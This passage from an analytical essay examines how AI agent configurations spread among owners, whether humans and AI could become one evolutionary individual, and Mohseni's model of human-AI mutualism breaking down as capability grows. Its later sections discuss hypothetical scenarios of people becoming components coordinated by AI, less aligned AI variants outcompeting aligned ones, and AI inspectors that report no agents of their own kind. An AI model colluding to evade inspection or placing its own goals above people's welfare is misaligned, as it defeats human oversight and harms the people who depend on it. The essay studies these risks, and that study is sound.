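Owners can prevent copying by keeping their configurations hidden from rivals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers harvest about 90 to 99 per cent less data because of new defences. If the rate of imitation in the earlier example fell by 90 per cent, from 1 to 0.1 a year, X would need 46 years instead of 4.6 to reach half of the owners. If it fell by 99 per cent, copying would be slower than growth. The real effect is probably smaller, because a rival may need only a small part of the data or may get it elsewhere. Secrecy also does little to protect configurations whose owners publish the weights, though some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences.

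Private data also limits copying. If X earns 10 per cent for Adler only because it has twenty years of Adler's customer records, Brandt can install every file except the records and still earn only 5 per cent. X's success then depends partly on its owner. Contacts, reputation and licences to trade limit copying in a similar way.

Some methods also become less profitable as more owners adopt them. Suppose X earns 10 per cent when it is rare but loses one percentage point for every tenth of owners who adopt it, while Y always earns 5 per cent. If *x* is the share of owners using X, its lead over Y is 5 − 10*x* points, which falls to zero when half of them use it. Imitation stops there because both methods earn the same. Both survive, but which owner uses which depends largely on who happened to observe whom, so the survival of different methods does not show that owners' differences have survived.

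### When copying suits each user but not the group

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates how two ways of using AI compete. People who use AI as a *complement* ask it for suggestions but do the work themselves, while people who use it as a *substitute* let it do most of the work. In every generation, people learn a skill from the most skilled person they can find. They then look at someone else at random, and the more skilled that person is, the more likely they are to adopt that person's way of using AI. No one in the model dies or goes bankrupt.

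Learners usually end up worse than whoever they copy, by an average error α, but their results vary by β, so one occasionally does better. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the error and the variation. In their main comparison, AI that acts as a complement reduces the error by 20 per cent and the variation by 5 per cent, while AI that acts as a substitute halves both.

An invented example shows why this creates a conflict. In a population of 1,000, let α be 5 and β be 1 without AI. In the distribution that Zhong and colleagues use, the average learner finishes 0.58β − α points above the model, where a negative value is a shortfall, and the best learner finishes about 7.5β − α points above it. If everyone uses a complement, the average learner falls short of the model by about 3.5 points and the best surpasses it by 3.1. If everyone uses a substitute, the average learner falls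 short by 2.2 points and the best surpasses the model by 1.2. The substitute is better for the typical person today, but with the complement, the standard that the next generation learns from rises more than twice as fast.

In a mixed population, everyone can learn from the same best person. People who use AI as a substitute therefore benefit from the discoveries of those who use it as a complement, and copy them with smaller errors. Zhong and colleagues found that substitution took over regardless of the starting mixture. When they put the two groups in separate populations, the substitute users were ahead at first, but the complement users overtook them after 18 generations.

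As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues propose dividing the population into groups that learn mostly among themselves. A group of complement users then keeps the benefit of its own discoveries, outperforms other groups, and is copied by them. This worked only when the boundaries between groups were strong. Under one set of assumptions, complements spread reliably only when more than about 90 per cent of the encounters in which people might copy each other took place within a group. For policy, they recommend preserving the boundaries between organisations, training specialised models for different settings instead of one general model, and using more varied training data.

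They acknowledge that the model has little direct empirical support and assumes a single AI system with fixed effects. AI might also speed up learning enough to make up for the lost variety. The boundary may be the hardest part to achieve, since a company that adopts a popular model copies from outside its group every time it upgrades. The secrecy and private data that prevent Brandt from catching up with Adler are boundaries of the same kind, so a regulator who removed them to help Brandt compete could also reduce the variety that both owners learn from.

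## Owners and agents as one evolving unit

Brandt can copy Adler's configuration and nothing else of Adler's, so competition can select configurations separately from owners. If each configuration instead passed only to heirs within one owner's family, competition could select only between pairs of owner and configuration, and neither partner would displace the other. If configuration X earns more only when Adler uses it, the pair already succeeds or fails as a whole. But it can evolve as a whole only if it also leaves descendants that are pairs of the same kind.

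### How separate things become one individual

In a *major transition in individuality*, things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something that reproduces as a unit. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. When the parts are relatives, biologists call the transition *fraternal*. For example, a skin cell helps keep alive the body's egg cells, which carry almost the same genes. In an *egalitarian* transition, the partners are unrelated. The complex cells of animals and plants began as an association between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium whose descendants are the mitochondria that supply the cell's energy.

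Unrelated partners have no shared genes to align their interests, so something else must keep them together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside circumstances can do this at first, and reports an experiment with two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green. The experimenters put equal mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 wells whose colour was closest to an even mixture and used two small samples from each to start the next 60. Mixed wells survived under this selection, even though the green strain grew faster and had taken over completely after 35 rounds in a comparison where the experimenters picked wells at random.

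The strains stayed together only because the experimenters discarded the wells that drifted furthest towards one colour. Rainey expects that if this selection continued, the cells would evolve their own ways of keeping the mixture stable, and the experimenters could eventually stop discarding wells.

### Children who inherit an AI

Rainey imagines a law that could do the experimenters' job for people and AI. It would require everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. The AI would not need to enter human DNA or copy itself. Children would resemble their parents, their AI would resemble their parents' AI, and pairings that led to more surviving children would become more common. Families could hand down hammers under the same rule, but Rainey thinks AI is different because it learns from its user and responds at once, so each can adapt to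 the other.

Rainey suggests that a child should probably inherit the AI from one parent only, as it does mitochondria. If both parents passed on mitochondria, the two lines could compete inside the child and harm it. Two sets of inherited agents in one household could likewise compete for the same computing budget.

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg later considered a very different arrangement. The opening of their article, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a single AI system spread through the world's institutions. The system never reproduces, but it learns from people, influences them and probably rewrites its own code. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) outlines a division of labour in which people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle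 information.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, concludes that such a system would mostly fall short of forming a new individual with people, because the combination has no offspring. It could still change which people do well. A new individual could form if AI lineages reproduced by themselves and then became partners of people, as the two microbes did, or if parents reliably passed AI on to their children. Rainey considers the second route the clearest candidate and calls it *autogenic* because the new partner, being made by people, comes from within the human lineage. Contagious cancers also come from within their hosts' lineage, but they became parasites rather than partners.

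Nobody has observed any of this happening to people and AI. Even *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Rainey's 2023 paper, calls attempts to picture such a transition more speculative than the issue's other lines of enquiry.

### Brandt's heirs

Suppose Brandt has two children and leaves each of them a copy of the fleet's configuration. One owner-agent pair has become two, and both resemble the original, at least on the AI side. But if one heir in twenty switches to a rival's configuration each year, only 21 per cent (0.95^30) still use the inherited one after 30 years. The others have a temperament partly inherited from their parents but use someone else's agents.

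Brandt could forbid the heirs to switch agents, which would tie the partners together as Rainey's law would. But families bound this way can't adopt anything better that a rival develops. They will fall behind families that switch unless the fit between family and agents is worth more than the improvements they miss.

Another difficulty is that Rainey's pairs multiply by having children rather than by getting richer. Clarke's fund ended up with 89 per cent of Clarke's and Diaz's combined wealth, but if each of them has one heir, there is still one pair of each kind. If every Diaz has three children and every Clarke has one, there will be 27 Diaz pairs for each Clarke pair after three generations, although the Diaz pairs may be much poorer. One could count money instead of heirs, but an estate that grows without dividing has not reproduced. Differences in how fast estates grow can still change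 who controls an economy, but they give selection little opportunity to fit families and agents to each other step by step.

Pairs also reproduce only as fast as the slower partner, so a configuration could change beyond recognition before selection had acted on two generations of pairs. Adler's fleet has no living partner.

### Agents that serve many owners

A configuration that ten thousand owners rent does not depend on any one of them. If an owner goes bankrupt, the configuration loses one customer, and if the provider withdraws it, the owners rent another. Similarly, Rainey argues that a person and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and none from anyone else later. A popular rented configuration is close to the opposite extreme, because many owners share it and each can switch to another.

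A firm might be a better candidate for such a unit than a family. In 2023, Rainey doubted that human groups could become units of this kind, because societies don't produce offspring societies as beehives produce new hives. Firms have the same limitation, since each new branch has to train its staff. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that AI could remove this limitation. A firm that kept its routines, knowledge and training methods in portable AI systems could copy them to a new place, hire people there and produce a firm much like itself.

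In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt develops the idea of owners and agents as one evolving unit and argues that firms would have an advantage if their people and agents depended on each other more closely. The analysis is theoretical and its results are preliminary.

In such a firm, however, only the AI is copied, and each branch has new people. A branch resembles its parent because of its agents, regardless of who fills the human jobs. Such firms are therefore weak evidence for a joint unit and fairly good evidence that configurations are the replicators, with employees among the things they need to run. Rainey expects these firms to select and retain people based on how well they comply with the AI's routines. The owner is in a better position than the employees, since whoever owns the first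 firm can also own its branches. But the owner could sell the shares without changing what the branches inherit.

### Copies that act as one organism

A fleet of copies could also become an individual by itself, much as related cells became bodies. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers hypothetical programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Because they would be cheap to copy, competition would push their wages down to the cost of the computing they use. Even a modest advantage could then let one lineage outbid the others for computers.

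Shulman thinks that willingness to be deleted would provide such an advantage. An employer could save a program at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short job, and delete the copy before it tired. The employer could also test thousands of training methods on different copies and keep only the best results. A program that cared about its own survival would object. Shulman uses the word *superorganism* for a group of related copies that accept deletion to serve shared aims. The group is then the unit of selection, and deleting one copy harms it about as little as losing a skin cell harms a body. Members agree to be replaced by fresh copies of a saved state so that their values don't drift apart, much as Adler could reset the fleet from a master file.

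The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced, arguing in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies which adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they learn, so a group that keeps returning to one saved mind will innovate less. He also argues that contracts and property rights already provide most of the benefits of coordination, probably at lower cost. Hanson accepts that copies trained for the same range of tasks would find it easier to share values, but sees no reason for this to produce very large superorganisms.

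Obedient agents already accept deletion, so they don't need to evolve that willingness, but they have no aims of their own. While Adler is alive and can change the mandate, the fleet is more like an organ than an organism. After Adler dies, it becomes much more like Shulman's case, but with a fixed mandate in place of shared values. Hanson's objection about innovation then applies in full.

### Which partner is the mitochondrion?

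Human mitochondrial DNA contains only 37 genes. Most of the genes of the bacterium that mitochondria descend from disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the host control. Yet mitochondria are in nearly every human cell, and their line has lasted for more than a billion years. A partner can therefore lose almost all its independence and still be very successful at persisting.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that people could end up in the role of mitochondria, although obedient agents seem the more natural counterpart because their owner holds the files and decides when to copy them. Once selection acts on the combination of owner and agent, it makes no difference which created the other. The part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information takes control. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary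 individual?* (2025) reports a similar suggestion from Rainey and Hochberg that people could become components of something AI coordinates.

One practical way to tell the roles apart is to see which partner can replace the other. Adler can restore a lost agent from a file, but the agents have no way to replace Adler. In the firm that copies itself, the agents hold the hiring rules and training courses, so they can replace any employee. The same agents can therefore be subordinate to the owner and in charge of the staff. Brandt's heirs might be somewhere in between if everything they know about the business came from the agents.

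Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many earlier evolutionary transitions the parts lost their autonomy and formed more stable wholes. That is a poor reason for people to welcome the change, because an owner, unlike a mitochondrion in a cell, has plans that the larger unit can frustrate.

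A person and an AI would not necessarily become one mind by becoming one unit of selection. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, separates the two questions and describes five levels of integration, from ordinary tool use to a system in which person and AI jointly maintain and revise their memories of events. According to Shi, the highest level has not been established. Someone who can't find the way home without a navigation program depends on it, but does not form a new individual with it.

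### When one partner stops needing the other

Mitochondria last because their hosts need them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do an essential job. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares this loss to the decline of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

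In Mohseni's model, people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Their relationship is a *mutualism* if both do better than they would without each other, which for people means better than before AI. Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without human help. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most 1 − *θ* of the resources, because human help is worth no more than that to it. If people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before, exchange alone can't give them that much once *θ* reaches two thirds. Exchange may fail at a much lower *θ*, because an AI with enough bargaining power can hold people to little more than they would get if negotiations collapsed, which may be less than they had before AI.

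After exchange fails, people remain better off than they were before AI only if the AI gives their welfare enough weight. Mohseni calls this weight *alignment*. The model of selection starts with five AI variants whose alignment ranges from 0 to 0.999, with 80 per cent of the population at 0.99 or above. Capability then rises a thousandfold. The table shows the capability at which the average human payoff falls below its level before AI.

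| Selection among variants | Capability, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|
| None | about 180 |
| Slow | about 110 |
| Medium | about 30 |
| Fast | about 7 |

Selection makes the breakdown happen earlier because variants that keep more for their own goals grow faster. The figures depend on one hypothetical path, in which Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains harder and can harm them more if bargaining fails. The result also requires variants that differ in alignment. An obedient agent doesn't bargain against its owner, so the table is not evidence that obedient agents would abandon their owners.

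Mohseni notes, however, that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, and alignment becomes a matter of how much that person cares about everyone else. On this reading, part of the model applies to Adler and Brandt. Variants that keep everything outgrow those that give away a share, unless the expected penalty for keeping everything is at least as large as that share. Brandt's agents pay out half their profits. If inspectors catch nine in ten fleets like Adler's, they must take from each one caught at least 56 per cent of what it would have reinvested, or fleets like Brandt's will lose ground. In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, too, selection favours helpful systems only once people back them.

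If the inspectors are themselves AI agents from the same population, and the agents that reinvest everything report nobody, detection gets worse as those agents spread. A penalty of 75 per cent would then stop agents like Adler's from outcompeting fleets like Brandt's only while agents like Adler's made up less than about 26 per cent of the population.

Being needed may not protect an individual owner either. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what an AI depends on, competition between them drives each one down to what it would get with no agreement. Brandt matters to a configuration's success only if Brandt contributes something that other owners can't. Twenty years of private customer records might be enough, but a bank account and a licence to trade would not.
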